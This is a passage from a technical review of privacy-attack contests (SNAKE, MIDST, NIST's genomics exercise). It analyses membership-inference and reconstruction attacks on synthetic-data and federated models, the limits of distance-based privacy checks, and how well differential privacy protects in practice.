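*TAMIS* (Andrey et al., 2025) reduced what the attacker needs to know. Its attack works out the generator's chosen combinations from the synthetic data alone, without shadow models. On replicas of SNAKE, it did as well as or better than MAMA-MIA, which the contest's winners had developed further in *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* (2024). Andrey and colleagues expected large households to be easier to detect than randomly chosen individuals, so SNAKE's results should not be read as the risk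 to an average person.

### MIDST: synthetic bank records from diffusion models

MIDST, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, tested diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. Companies have begun to use them to generate synthetic tables because the results closely resemble real data. The models in the contest had no DP guarantee, and the only protection for the real records was the release of artificial ones in their place.

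The real records came from Berka, a public dataset of about a million transactions by some 5,300 clients of a Czech bank. Each model used a random sample of 20,000 transactions (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026, *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025*). In the single-table tracks, participants could attack TabDDPM or TabSyn models. In the multi-table tracks, they attacked ClavaDDPM, which also learns from linked tables about accounts, clients and loans.

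White-box attackers received the models and their synthetic records, while black-box attackers received only the synthetic records. For each type of model, the organisers supplied 30 shadow models with their training data, and used another 20 models for the leaderboard and 20 for the final ranking. Vector Institute's *Announcing the Winners of the MIDST Challenge!* (2025) reports a total of 450 models and about 1,500 hours of computation.

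The organisers received over 700 submissions from 71 participants. A team called Tartan Federer won all four tracks. The table gives its final scores and those of the runners-up, as TPR at an FPR of 10%:

| Track | Tartan Federer | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, single table | 46% | 39% (Yan Pang) |
| White-box, multi-table | 35% | None |
| Black-box, single table | 25% | 22% (CITADEL & UQAM) |
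| Black-box, multi-table | 23% | 20% (Cyber@BGU) |

Each final model had 100 members and 100 non-members as challenge points, so each track had 2,000 of each. In the first track, Tartan Federer therefore identified about 920 members while wrongly labelling 200 non-members as members. In the white-box multi-table track, no other team did significantly better than guessing, so the evidence of a leak there depended on one team's entry, as it had in SNAKE.

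#### How a diffusion model adds and removes noise

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. During training, the program takes a real record x₀ and mixes it with random noise u:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · u

The time step t sets the amount of noise. The value of αₜ falls from close to 1 at early steps, when the record is nearly intact, to close to 0 at late steps, when almost only noise remains. The model receives xₜ and t and predicts the noise u. Its error, or loss, is the squared difference between its prediction and u.

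Suppose a transaction has a rescaled amount of 1.5, the noise is −0.5 and αₜ is 0.64. The mixture is 0.8 · 1.5 + 0.6 · (−0.5) = 0.9. If the model predicts noise of −0.4, the loss is 0.1², or 0.01. To create a synthetic record, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the predicted noise until a realistic transaction remains. Categories such as payment type need a different kind of noise, which randomly switches one value for another.

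Training uses each training record thousands of times with fresh noise and adjusts the model to reduce its loss on those records. The model therefore tends to predict the noise slightly better for them than for other transactions from the same bank. *OMS*, a paper on attacks against diffusion models, points out that this does not always hold. A very common transaction, for instance, may have a low loss whether or not it was in the training data.

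#### Learning from thousands of losses

The Tartan Federer team, from Carnegie Mellon University, began with SecMI, a leading attack on image models. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Winning the MIDST Challenge* that it did little better than guessing on bank records. A simpler attack, which added the same noise sample to every record and measured the loss, worked better. But of the 1,000 noise samples they tried, some were useless and others gave a fairly good attack.

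An attacker cannot know in advance which noise will work best, so the team used many samples and let a small neural network learn how to combine them. For TabDDPM, they measured the loss on each record with 300 noise samples at seven time steps, from 5 to 100. That gave 2,100 numbers per record. They trained the network on 20 of the organisers' shadow models and checked it on the other ten. These were the white-box results:

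| Attack | TabDDPM | ClavaDDPM |
|---|---|---|
| One noise sample at step 1,000 | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| One noise sample at step 50 | 24.7% | 22.1% |
| Best of 1,000 noise samples at step 50 | 36.3% | 28.9% |
| Network trained on many losses | 44.8% | 32.2% |

The attack fails at step 1,000, probably because the noise leaves so little of the record. At step 50, the trained network identified nearly twice as many TabDDPM members as a single noise sample did. It also did better than the best of 1,000 noise samples, which the team could pick out only because it already knew which records were members.

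In the black-box tracks, the team could not measure losses on the original model, so it trained a second one on the published synthetic records. If the original model has learned some training records too closely, it will generate slightly too many synthetic records near them. The second model learns part of this pattern, but more weakly, which fits the drop in the score from 46% to 25%.

#### The other attacks

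Yan Pang, the runner-up in the white-box single-table track, compared gradients, which show how a record would change the model in further training. *MIA-EPT* (German, Samira and colleagues, 2025) describes Cyber@BGU's attack, which needs only the synthetic data. The attack predicts each field of a record from the other fields and uses the errors as signs of membership.

CITADEL & UQAM combined several weaker attacks into an ensemble. For each challenge point, the team calculated:

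- its distance from the closest synthetic record and its average distance from the nearest 5 to 50,
- the number of synthetic records close to it,
- its score under DOMIAS, the method that SNAKE's winners had extended,
- its score under RMIA, which uses shadow models to compare the record's likelihood with that of other records.

A classifier based on decision trees then learned from shadow models how much weight to give each of these numbers and the record's own numerical values. Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues (2026), in *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models*, later tested the ensemble's components separately and together. On the bank data, the distances, DOMIAS and RMIA were each hardly better than guessing when used alone, but they worked well together. On a set of hospital records, the distances alone were enough.

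### Why distance to the closest record misses the leak

Many companies that sell synthetic data test its privacy using the distance to the closest record (DCR), which takes much less computation. The tester measures how far each synthetic record is from the nearest training record, then does the same for real records held back from training. If the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than the held-back ones, the dataset passes. To focus on the closest matches, testers often compare the 5th percentile of the two sets of distances.

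In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) generated more than 10,000 datasets using three older types of generator and three sources of data. Every dataset passed in seven of the nine combinations, but membership attacks on the most exposed records often succeeded. In some cases, the attacks ranked datasets that contained the target above those that didn't more than 80% of the time. For one combination, the researchers attacked every training record and found that about 20% were noticeably at risk.

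On TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM datasets that had passed the check, Tartan Federer's attack identified more than 10% of the members without mislabelling any of the 200 non-members tested for each model.

The DCR check misses such leaks partly because it looks for near-copies. A model can also reveal a training record by making similar records slightly too common, even if no synthetic record is close to it. DCR also describes the dataset as a whole, so it can hide a few people who are badly exposed, as average accuracy does.

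The amount of synthetic data published doesn't affect the check's result either. If a company publishes ten times as many records from the same model, the typical distances stay the same, but an attacker has ten times as much evidence. In tests with 20,000 training records, this raised the black-box score from 24% to 33%, according to Vector Institute's *Privacy Potions for Production*, a white paper that followed the contest.

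DCR can also raise false alarms. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) notes that if the real records are close together, the synthetic ones will be close to them too, whether or not any particular person was in the training data. Comparing the distances with those for held-back records reduces this problem, but some testers use the raw distance as a privacy score.

Distance is still useful for finding copied records. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Synthetic Data Under Conservative Threat Models*, Ward (2026) found that distance-based attacks got their best results from a few generators that had almost copied their training records. A dataset that fails a distance check may therefore have a serious privacy problem, but passing is only weak evidence that it is safe. In *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines successfully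 attacked every combination of dataset and generator they tried, although standard open-source metrics had very often rated the generator "safe".

### What makes a model leak more

The white paper, which the Vector Institute wrote with Accenture, EY, Hitachi Rail and Unilever, used Tartan Federer's attack to find out which choices affect leakage. The amount of training data had one of the largest effects:

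| Training records | White-box score | Black-box score |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 60.7% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 57.0% | 34% |
| 20,000 | 43.0% | 24% |
| 50,000 | 19.1% | 11% |
| 100,000 | 13.9% | 10% |

With 100,000 training records, the black-box attack did no better than guessing, so MIDST's headline scores depend heavily on the organisers' decision to train on 20,000 transactions.

Part of this effect comes from repetition. The number of training steps was apparently the same for every size, so the program used each record about 41,000 times with 20,000 records, but only about 8,200 times with 100,000. With 20,000 records, cutting the steps from 200,000 to 50,000 reduced leakage, lowering the white-box score from 42.5% to 26%. That is still higher than the 19.1% for 50,000 records, even though the program used each of those records more often. More data therefore seems to reduce leakage even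 apart from its effect on repetition.

The white paper concludes that larger training sets improve both privacy and quality, but its figures only partly support this. With larger training sets, the distributions of individual columns became more accurate, but the synthetic data covered less of the variety in the real data (the score for this fell from 0.61 to 0.34). Models trained on the synthetic data also became worse at predicting numerical values. The data might therefore suit a bank that wants realistic totals but not one that wants to study unusual customers.

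Other settings mattered too:

- **Model size.** The smallest model had a white-box score of 24.5%, compared with 43% for the standard one and 44.7% for the largest, when all three trained for the same number of steps. Quality showed no clear trend.
- **Amount of synthetic data.** Publishing ten times as many records as there were in the training data raised the black-box score from 34% to 48% for 10,000 training records, but only from 10% to 11% for 100,000.
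- **Number of noise steps.** With only ten steps the white-box score was 18.9%, but the synthetic data was poor. From 100 steps upwards, the score stayed at about 44%.

The attack also worked under less favourable conditions. When the attacker's data came from different accounts or a later period, or had half of its columns replaced with random values, the white-box score stayed between 41% and 45%. One shadow model gave 42.3%, and 50 gave 45.9%. Ward objects that many attacks assume knowledge of the generator that a careful publisher would withhold, and the results on this point are mixed. Shadow models larger than the target worked just as well, but the black-box score fell from 25.2% to 13.5% with much smaller ones and to 10.6% with severely undertrained ones.

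Zamanlooy and colleagues repeated many of these tests on about 100,000 records of diabetes patients from American hospitals, and with another diffusion model, TabDiff. More training data again reduced leakage, and longer training increased it. Using larger batches, meaning more records in each training step, made ClavaDDPM leak more to Tartan Federer's attack but generally made TabDiff leak less, so a company cannot assume that settings that are safe for one model are safe for another. For TabDiff, the DCR stayed near its ideal value in almost every test, even as the attacks became much more successful.

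### What MIDST left open

The contest does not show whether TabSyn is safer than TabDDPM. The ranking counted each team's best score against either model, and most teams attacked only TabDDPM. The few that attacked both did better against TabDDPM, which could mean that TabSyn is more resistant. It could also reflect a lack of suitable attacks, because TabSyn first converts each record into an abstract list of numbers and adds the noise to that list, and researchers had developed few attacks for such models. In *Membership Inference over Diffusion-models-based Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), Cheng and Bahmani report that their SecMI attack on TabSyn failed, but they warn that this does not make the model free of privacy risks. In 2026, Zamanlooy and colleagues still considered developing a strong attack on this type of model an open problem.

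The multi-table scores may be too low for a similar reason. They were lower than the single-table scores, even though linked tables give an attacker more information. *FERMI* (Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues, 2026) observes that no team made meaningful use of the additional tables. The paper's own attack learns from linked tables while it trains on shadow models, then needs only the target's row from one table. It raised the TPR by up to 53% over single-table attacks with white-box access, and by up to 22% with black-box access.

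A successful attack in MIDST also reveals less than the white paper suggests. The non-members in the contest were transactions from the same bank as the members, so the attacks showed only which of the bank's transactions were in the training sample. They did not reveal that someone was a customer of the bank, which is the white paper's example, because an attacker who holds the exact record of a person's transaction there already knows that. The same result would be more serious if membership were itself sensitive, as with a model trained only on cancer patients.

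The attacks showed that synthetic records do not protect people simply because they are artificial. They could not refute a stated ε, because the models had no DP guarantee. According to the white paper, DP remains the strongest protection in theory but often severely reduces the quality of data from diffusion models. MIDST did not measure how much a given ε would have lowered the 46% or reduced accuracy.

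## Differential privacy at three strengths in NIST's genomics exercise

The organisers of NIST's 2025 exercise trained models without differential privacy (DP), with ε = 200 and with ε = 10, and invited the public to attack all three kinds. MIDST had lacked this comparison. Mitchell explained in *Developing Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2025) that one of the organisers' questions was whether DP can help even when ε is so large that the noise hardly affects the model's usefulness. Liu and Smith had relied on noise this weak when they set ε above 500.

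### Soybeans in place of patients

Genetic data is very hard to make anonymous. Mitchell cites an estimate that 75 independent variants (positions where genomes differ between individuals) would be enough to identify anyone in the world. To avoid putting people at risk, NIST used soybean data in the first phase, from March to July 2025, and dog data in the second, in June and July. It had planned to use cancer data for the second phase. According to NIST's *Submit* page, each phase had one problem on membership inference and one on reconstruction.

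The soybean models predicted which of four colours a plant's seed coat would be. The organisers divided the plants into five parts. Four clients each trained a model on one part, and nobody trained on the fifth. Some clients had about 50 plants and others about 200, and the organisers made the groups slightly different genetically, as patients at different hospitals would be. With 125,767 variants in each record and so few plants, a model can easily memorise its training data.

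In the threat model, the attacker runs the central server and colludes with one client. The attacker can query each client's model but cannot see its weights, which a real server would receive. Every team got the list of client 4's training records, as if that client were the colluder. For each client, the teams also received "relevant" records, which might be in the training data, and "external" records, which were not. They had to say which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 challenge records.

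Teams submitted their answers but not their code. They could make three attempts before each leaderboard update, and NIST counted the best one.

### Seven simple attacks and a final classifier

The best overall result on the soybean membership problem came from de Carvalho Bertoli, who described the attack in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026). The attack does not use shadow models, because there were at most 95 relevant records per client, too few to train reliable ones. It works like this:

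1. The attacker queries a client's model with the relevant and external records and notes the probability it gives to each colour.
2. Seven simple attack models, including a decision tree, a small neural network and logistic regression, learn to tell the relevant records from the external ones by these probabilities and the plant's true colour.
3. The attacker describes each record by eight numbers: the seven attack models' scores and the client model's error on that record.
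4. A final classifier learns from client 4's records, for which the attacker knows the right answers, how to combine the eight numbers.
5. The attacker adjusts this classifier to each of the other clients, using their external records as known non-members, and scores the challenge records.

The labels in step 2 are partly wrong. Only 13 of client 4's 23 relevant records were members, so the simple models learned to treat the other 10 as members too. The final classifier can partly correct for this because it learns from the true answers.

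The attack assigns a challenge record to the client with the highest score, but only if that score is high for that client and more than 1.5 times the record's average across all three remaining clients. Scores of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.15 average 0.30, which sets the limit at 0.45, so the attack can assign the record to the first client if 0.60 is also high for that client. With scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, the limit is 0.525, and the attack labels the record as unused by any client. In the contest, de Carvalho Bertoli settled such cases by looking at plots of the scores. The paper uses a fixed rule instead, so rerunning the published method may give slightly different answers.

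Little of this required new tools. The seven simple models came from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free attack library listed on NIST's *Resources* page. A participant called m00c0w used the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with NIST's problem statement and background material to create what NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) calls a "highly successful attack model".

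### The scores on 73 challenge records

The table gives the share of challenge records that each attack assigned correctly, with the number of records in brackets.

| Attack | No DP | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Carvalho Bertoli's attack | 53.42% (39) | 38.36% (28) | 24.66% (18) |
| Best score by any of the seven other attacks | 30.14% (22) | 28.77% (21) | 27.40% (20) |
| Random assignment, by de Carvalho Bertoli's estimate | about 26% | about 26% | about 26% |

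Guessing among the four clients and "none" with equal probability would be right 20% of the time on average. The 26% estimate is probably higher because the groups differ in size.

Without DP, the winning attack clearly beat the next-best one, a simpler attack that de Carvalho Bertoli had also developed. At ε = 200, it led by only seven records, which is not statistically significant. The paper reports a z-statistic of 1.44, but the counts give about 1.23. Both are below the usual threshold of 1.96.

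De Carvalho Bertoli takes the small lead at ε = 200 as evidence that the defence works. But two attacks can do equally well against a defence that leaks a lot, so comparing the results with guessing is more informative. If each answer had a 26% chance of being right, an attacker would get 28 or more right only about 1.4% of the time. The best of three independent attempts would reach that score about 4% of the time. The model with ε = 200 probably leaked something, though the evidence is not strong.

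The drop from 53% with no DP to 25% at ε = 10 is clearly larger than chance would explain (z is about 3.6). With only 73 records, neither the step from 53% to 38% nor the step from 38% to 25% is significant on its own (z is about 1.8 for each). These tests treat the scores as if they came from different sets of records, but all three come from the same 73, so a record-by-record comparison would be more exact.

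NIST describes the results differently. According to its presentation, the models with ε = 10, ε = 200 and no DP were about equally resistant to the most successful membership attacks. NIST reports an 80% success rate for the best attack on the most vulnerable client, but gives no false positive rate. Mitchell similarly reported in June 2025 that most teams re-identified 20–30% of the records, even when the models used DP.

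The other attacks in de Carvalho Bertoli's table also did not become consistently less successful as ε fell. Most did little better than guessing on the undefended model, so they could hardly do much worse on a protected one. The winning attack is a better measure of DP's effect because it worked well on the undefended model. Still, one attack and 73 records are a weak basis for choosing between the two accounts.

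Another possible reason for the disagreement is that the clients' plants were genetically different. One of MITRE's teams assumed that soybeans from the same region have similar genomes, and trained classifiers on the relevant and external records. An attacker who knows what client 2's plants usually look like may assign similar plants to client 2 and be right more often than chance, even if the model has memorised nothing. DP is not meant to prevent such guesses, so they would work about equally well at every ε. The exercise did not measure how many correct answers came from this resemblance.

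### Thirteen members of client 4

De Carvalho Bertoli also calculated the true positive rate at low false positive rates, but could do so only for client 4, whose members were known. The test used 13 members and 103 non-members, and compared the winning attack with a version of LiRA that needs no shadow models.

| Privacy setting | False positives allowed | Winning attack | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
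| No DP | 1% (one record) | 46% (6 of 13) | 92% (12 of 13) |
| No DP | 3% (three records) | 100% (13) | 100% (13) |
| ε = 200 | 1% | 31% (4) | 0% |
| ε = 200 | 3% | 38% (5) | 8% (1) |
| ε = 10 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| ε = 10 | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The undefended model clearly leaked, since two attacks found all 13 members with at most three false accusations. The evidence is much weaker at ε = 200. Finding four of the 13 members with one false accusation among 103 non-members gives a minimum ε of ln(0.308 / 0.0097), or about 3.5, if the measured rates are exact. Under the 95% confidence limits described earlier, the true positive rate could be as low as 9.1% and the false positive rate as high as 5.3%, which reduces the minimum ε to about 0.5.

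Even 0.5 may be too high. All 13 members were among client 4's relevant records, and the seven simple models had apparently already learned to label those records "member". The paper cross-validated the final classifier, scoring each record with a version trained on other records, but does not describe doing this for the simple models. The attack may therefore have recognised some records from its own training. If so, this did not help at ε = 10, where the attack identified no members.

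De Carvalho Bertoli also reports that the final classifier was 90.8% accurate in a separate validation on client 4. That is only two percentage points better than always answering "non-member", which would be right 88.8% of the time because 103 of the 116 records were non-members.

The zeros at ε = 10 cannot confirm the guarantee, because an attack that finds none of 13 members could still have a true positive rate of up to about 25%. Even a perfect attack, correct about all 13 members and all 103 non-members, would show only that ε is at least 3.1. The test therefore could not have refuted a claim of ε = 10, even if a programming error had removed all the noise.

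A larger test using the full soybean collection, which NIST puts at about 15,000 plants, would have a similar limit. If half the plants were members, a perfect attack with one guess per plant would show only that ε is at least about 7.6. To test a claim of ε = 10, an auditor would need to train many models and make guesses about each one.

### What the noise cost in accuracy

To measure the loss of usefulness, de Carvalho Bertoli reserved a fifth of the soybean data for testing and trained new models on the rest in a simulated federation of four clients. The clients trained for 50 rounds, making 1, 5 or 20 passes through their data in each round, and the server averaged their models between rounds.

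| Privacy setting | Share of plants classified correctly after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| No DP | about 93% |
| ε = 200 | 80–85% |
| ε = 10 | 16–47% |
| Random guessing among four colours | about 25% |

The model lost roughly ten percentage points at ε = 200 but remained useful. At ε = 10 it learned little or nothing, and changing the number of passes did not close the gap. De Carvalho Bertoli concludes that DP alone may not be enough for this kind of data. The simulation divided the plants evenly among the clients, so the loss might be greater with more realistic differences between clients.

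Teams attacked models that the clients had trained for 100 epochs, or complete passes through the data, without any averaging, rather than the models in this simulation. This favours the attacker because the model has more opportunity to memorise each plant. De Carvalho Bertoli notes that real federated systems usually make far fewer passes per round. Over many rounds, though, the total can be just as large. For example, five passes in each of 50 rounds make 250. The paper does not test whether averaging the models reduces the leak.

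NIST's organisers chose ε so that each model, except the smallest client's, would classify at least 70% of its own training data correctly. This required an ε of at least 5 for the soybean problems and at least 20 for the harder dog problems. A model can meet this standard by memorising its training data, so meeting it is consistent with the poor results on new plants at ε = 10.

NIST reports that as the organisers lowered ε, "we lost utility before we gained privacy". Membership attacks still succeeded on models that had completely failed at their task. This is possible because an attack can exploit the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data, even when the model predicts new data poorly. Suppose a model predicts the right colour for 70% of the plants it trained on but only 30% of new ones. It would be nearly useless for predicting colours, but an attacker who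 answers "member" whenever the model is right would have a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%.

This also means that poor accuracy is not evidence of privacy. A model that has memorised a few records without learning any general rule can be inaccurate and still leak them. However, ETH SRI found that some systems in the pandemic task behaved like random models and were relatively secure.

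### Why weak noise can still help

At ε = 200, differential privacy (DP) guarantees practically no protection, yet the winning attack found fewer of client 4's members than it did without DP. There are several possible reasons.

The attackers in NIST's exercise could only query finished models, so they were far weaker than the worst-case attacker DP has to withstand. They also had to identify whichever plants were in the test, and those may have been much less exposed than the worst-case record.

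The training method also limits the influence of unusual plants. Training with DP clipped each plant's gradient to a maximum length of 2, so a gradient of length 10 would shrink to a fifth of its size before it could affect the model. Clipping gives no DP guarantee without noise, but it can still make memorisation harder. Earlier experiments by Aerni and colleagues fit this explanation, since DP-SGD leaked less than other empirical defences even with ε in the thousands.

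Some of the difference may come from two other changes in training, rather than from DP's noise or clipping. The models without DP used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and a different method of rescaling values inside the network, either of which could change how much a model memorises. The organisers could have separated these effects by training another model with the DP models' optimiser and rescaling method but without noise or clipping.

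The protection observed at ε = 200 applies only to the attacks that people tried. LiRA found none of client 4's members at the stricter false positive rate, while the winning attack found four. If de Carvalho Bertoli had tested only LiRA, the noise would have looked better than it was. (With so few members, even this difference could be luck: if the two attacks were equally good, all four would favour the winning attack one time in 16.)

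A real server could also use information that the exercise withheld. *Securing Genomic Data Against Inference Attacks in Federated Learning Environments* (2025) compared three attacks on a federated system trained on artificial genomes, and the most effective one used gradients. Its precision of 0.79 and F1 score of 0.87 imply that it found about 97% of the members, and that 21% of the records it labelled as members were not. These figures are hard to judge without the share of members in the test, because if 79% of the records had been members, labelling every record as a member would have done just as well. Still, the result is a reason to test DP models against attacks with access to the updates, which de Carvalho Bertoli's attack did not have.

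### A better attack on the dogs' genomes

The reconstruction problems show how much a result can depend on the attacker's method. Teams tried to recover genetic data from a client's update. Most of a genome is the same in every member of a species and publicly known, so an attacker can get most of it right without learning anything about an individual. NIST therefore gave extra points for about 30 genes that vary widely and are fairly independent of one another. Together, these genes uniquely identify more than 80% of the individuals in the data.

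On the soybean data, attackers recovered less than 10% of these identifying genes. The amount of noise made some difference, but reconstruction was difficult even without DP. Part of the difficulty was the data's format, one-hot encoding. Each position in the genome becomes four columns, one for each DNA letter, with a 1 in the correct column and 0 in the others, so C might become 0100. An attacker who fills in only zeros therefore gets three-quarters of the columns right without recovering any letters.

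The first attacks on the dog data had similar trouble, and the data was equally resistant at ε = 20, at ε = 200 and with no DP. The organisers then gave the problem separately to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and to MITRE. Both found ways to reduce the number of columns and ensure that each group of four contained exactly one 1. Their attacks recovered up to 40% of the identifying genes. The data had always been vulnerable, and the earlier attacks failed because they did not suit its format.

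In another task, "Hound Hunt", attackers had to tell whether an update included data from a hound. They did no better than chance.

NIST concluded that DP "didn't seem to do much" at values of ε that left the models accurate enough. It recommends using public knowledge about genomes to reduce the thousands of columns to a much smaller number before adding noise. This gives the model an easier task and may keep it accurate enough at a smaller ε. De Carvalho Bertoli suggests also using secure aggregation, which would let the server see only the combined update, so it could no longer query each client's model separately.

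The testbed's code and the soybean data are now public, according to NIST's *PETs Testbeds* page, so other researchers can try these ideas on the same data. They can also train as many models as they need for a proper audit, which the 2025 participants could not do because they had only a handful of finished models and 73 challenge records.

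## How far contest results carry over to real data

Many of the contests used soybean data, simulated people or public bank records in place of confidential data. Their scores could overstate or understate the risk to a hospital's patients, for example. Contests give attackers help that few real attackers have, such as ready-made shadow models, but they also limit the attackers' time and leave out information that a real attacker could collect elsewhere.

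### Precision and the share of members

In MICO and MIDST, about half of the challenge points were members. A real attacker often has a long list of candidates, most of whom are not in the data at all, and needs to know what share of the accusations would be right. This share is the attack's precision. If p is the share of members among the candidates (the base rate, or prior), then

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

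The winning black-box attack on single tables in MIDST had a true positive rate (TPR) of 25% at a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%. With 10,000 candidates, it would give these results:

| Members among the candidates | Members named | Non-members named | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (half) | 1,250 | 500 | 71% |
| 1,000 (one in ten) | 250 | 900 | 22% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 25 | 990 | 2.5% |

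The attack is equally good in all three cases, since being flagged always multiplies a person's odds of being a member by TPR/FPR, or 2.5. But if only one candidate in a hundred is a member, an insurer that acted on the list of flagged people would be wrong about 39 out of 40 of them.

Attackers can raise their precision by accusing fewer people. An attack with a TPR of 10% at an FPR of 0.1% multiplies the odds that an accused person is a member by 100, so about half of its accusations are right even when only one candidate in a hundred is a member. For 95% of its accusations to be right, an attack needs a TPR at least 19 times its FPR if half of the candidates are members, 171 times if one in ten is, and 1,881 times if one in a hundred is.

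The MIDST organisers also used the correct answers to find the threshold that gave an FPR of exactly 10%, but a real attacker has to choose the threshold without the answers. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested LiRA under this condition, with 256 shadow models for each target. They also trained the target models with standard techniques to reduce overfitting, where a model fits its training records much better than new ones. These techniques alone weakened the attack considerably. Thresholds that worked on the shadow models often gave a different FPR on the target, and when at most 10% of the candidates were members, precision often fell from nearly perfect to much lower levels.

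Jebreel and Sánchez also found that the records LiRA flagged at very low false positive rates changed when they retrained the same model with a different random seed. An auditor therefore cannot rely on one run to list the few people who need extra protection. But a record that leaks from the model a company publishes is still exposed, even if LiRA would not flag it after retraining.

### A critical review of 61 tests

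In March 2026, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, argued that membership inference is a weak threat in practice. They set five conditions that an attack must meet to count as a real threat:

- **Disclosure.** Learning that someone is a member must reveal something sensitive, using only background knowledge that an attacker could plausibly have.
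- **No overfitting.** The target model's accuracy on its training data is at most ten percentage points higher than on new data.
- **Competitive accuracy.** The model is within 5% of the best known accuracy for its task, so that somebody might actually use it.
- **Reliability.** The attack's precision is at least 95% when 10% of the candidates are members, with an FPR close to zero.
- **Cost.** The attack takes less computation than training the target model did.

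They applied the conditions to 13 well-known attacks on classifiers. The original papers reported tests of 61 combinations of attack and dataset, but some papers left out the necessary figures.

| Condition | Combinations with enough information | Combinations that met it |
|---|---|---|
| No overfitting | 37 | 10 |
| Competitive accuracy | 50 | 12 |
| Reliability | 51 | 16 |

Eight of the 13 attacks required too much computation by the review's standard, and none met all of the last four conditions. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that developers who use differential privacy (DP) to stop these attacks give up accuracy for little benefit.

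The figure of 16 out of 61 combines old and new attacks. The three earliest attacks were not reliable in any of their 16 combinations, whereas LiRA and a newer attack, RMIA, were reliable in nine of their ten, so reliability has improved a great deal. These attacks reach high precision by flagging very few people as members. RMIA identified only 0.06% to 3.5% of the members, though even 0.06% of a million members is 600 people. The review may overrate some attacks, because it treats an observed FPR of zero as perfect precision at any base rate, and a finite test cannot prove that the true rate is zero.

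The condition on compute is harder to defend. The review classes any attack that needs two or more additional models as computationally demanding, but small models train quickly. At MICO's average of 15 minutes per model, training 256 shadow models would take 64 hours.

The disclosure condition is based on what Jebreel and colleagues call the membership paradox. If the training data covers only part of a population, a record that matches what the attacker knows about someone could belong to another person, so nobody can be sure whose it is. If the data covers everyone, membership is not a secret. This argument is convincing for short records, such as age, sex and town, but much less so for a genome with over 100,000 variants, which almost no two people share. Jebreel and colleagues also accept that membership can be sensitive by itself, for example if all the records come from an addiction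 clinic.

### The person at greatest risk

The base rate depends on what the attacker already knows as well as on the data. For someone who picks names from a telephone book, the chance that a given person took part in a cancer study may be far less than 1%. For a colleague who knows that the person joined one of two studies, the chance is 50%, so the even split in MIDST is realistic for that attacker.

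A privacy guarantee also has to protect the person at greatest risk. In experiments by Aerni and colleagues on undefended image classifiers, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was about 4% across all images but 99.9% for the most vulnerable one. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, these rates give a precision of 29% across all images and 91% for the most vulnerable one. A low base rate therefore gives the most vulnerable person much less protection than it gives most people.

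Attackers can also learn more over time. Aircloak could change Diffix after each attack, but nobody can recall a dataset that others have copied. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, used AI agents to attack two old datasets of this kind. These agents are language models that plan their own steps, run programs and, in some cases, search the web.

One release was the Netflix Prize data, which lists subscribers' film ratings without their names. Researchers had shown in 2008 that a few known ratings were enough to find someone's record. Ko and colleagues took samples of 1,000 subscribers and gave the attacker two of a subscriber's ratings, with errors of up to one star in the score and three weeks in the date. The 2008 method found the right record in 56–60% of cases, a GPT-5 agent in 79%, and a Claude 4.5 agent in 53%. With eight known ratings, all three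 were right at least 97% of the time, so the GPT-5 agent's advantage was greatest when the attacker knew very little.

The other release was a set of search histories that the internet company AOL published in 2006. Ko and colleagues removed histories in which users had searched for their own names, then selected 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access linked ten of these histories to specific people, and the researchers confirmed the identities from public sources. The result shows that the data still puts people at risk about 20 years after its release, but the one-in-four rate can't be applied to all users because the researchers chose promising cases.

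### Comparing a contest with a particular release

*Attaxonomy*, the framework that Cummings and colleagues applied to the Israeli birth register, can help a data holder decide whether a contest result is relevant. It divides an attack into three roles. The "crafter" determines the dataset and the target, the attacker has certain access, knowledge and goals, and the "evaluator" decides what counts as success. The table uses these roles to compare MIDST's black-box attacks on single tables with a baby-shop chain's attack on the birth register.

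| Assumption | MIDST | Baby shops and the birth register |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Random sample of 20,000 transactions | About 166,000 births from 2014 |
| Unit of privacy | One transaction | One birth, or one mother |
| Target | Randomly chosen | A particular customer, or anyone |
| Access | Synthetic records | Synthetic records and the results of quality checks |
| Knowledge of the population | Similar transactions and 30 shadow models | Official birth statistics |
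| Knowledge of the target | The complete record | Sex and birth date, from purchases |
| Goal | Membership | Another detail, such as the mother's number of children |
| Baseline | Random guessing | The same chain without the synthetic records |
| Measure of success | TPR at an FPR of 10% | Share of exactly correct answers |

The two attacks have little in common except access to synthetic records. The chain already knows that its customer had a baby, so a membership score doesn't measure what else the chain could learn. A relevant test would compare its guesses about the mother with those it could make from the purchases and official statistics alone. One of Israel's health service organisations is much closer to the MIDST attacker, because it could train shadow models on its own members' records.

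The framework also shows gaps in the theory. An earlier theorem by Balle and colleagues limits the chance of reconstructing a record to e^ε times the chance of guessing it without the release. The theorem assumes that the attacker knows every other record. Cummings and colleagues derived related limits for an attacker, such as a curious neighbour, who knows only the general distribution. With the register's ε of 9.98, the factor in Balle's theorem is about 21,600. If the chance of guessing the record without the release is one in a million, the limit is about 2.2%. If that chance is one in a thousand, the limit is above 100% and rules nothing out.

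### Attackers with outside data

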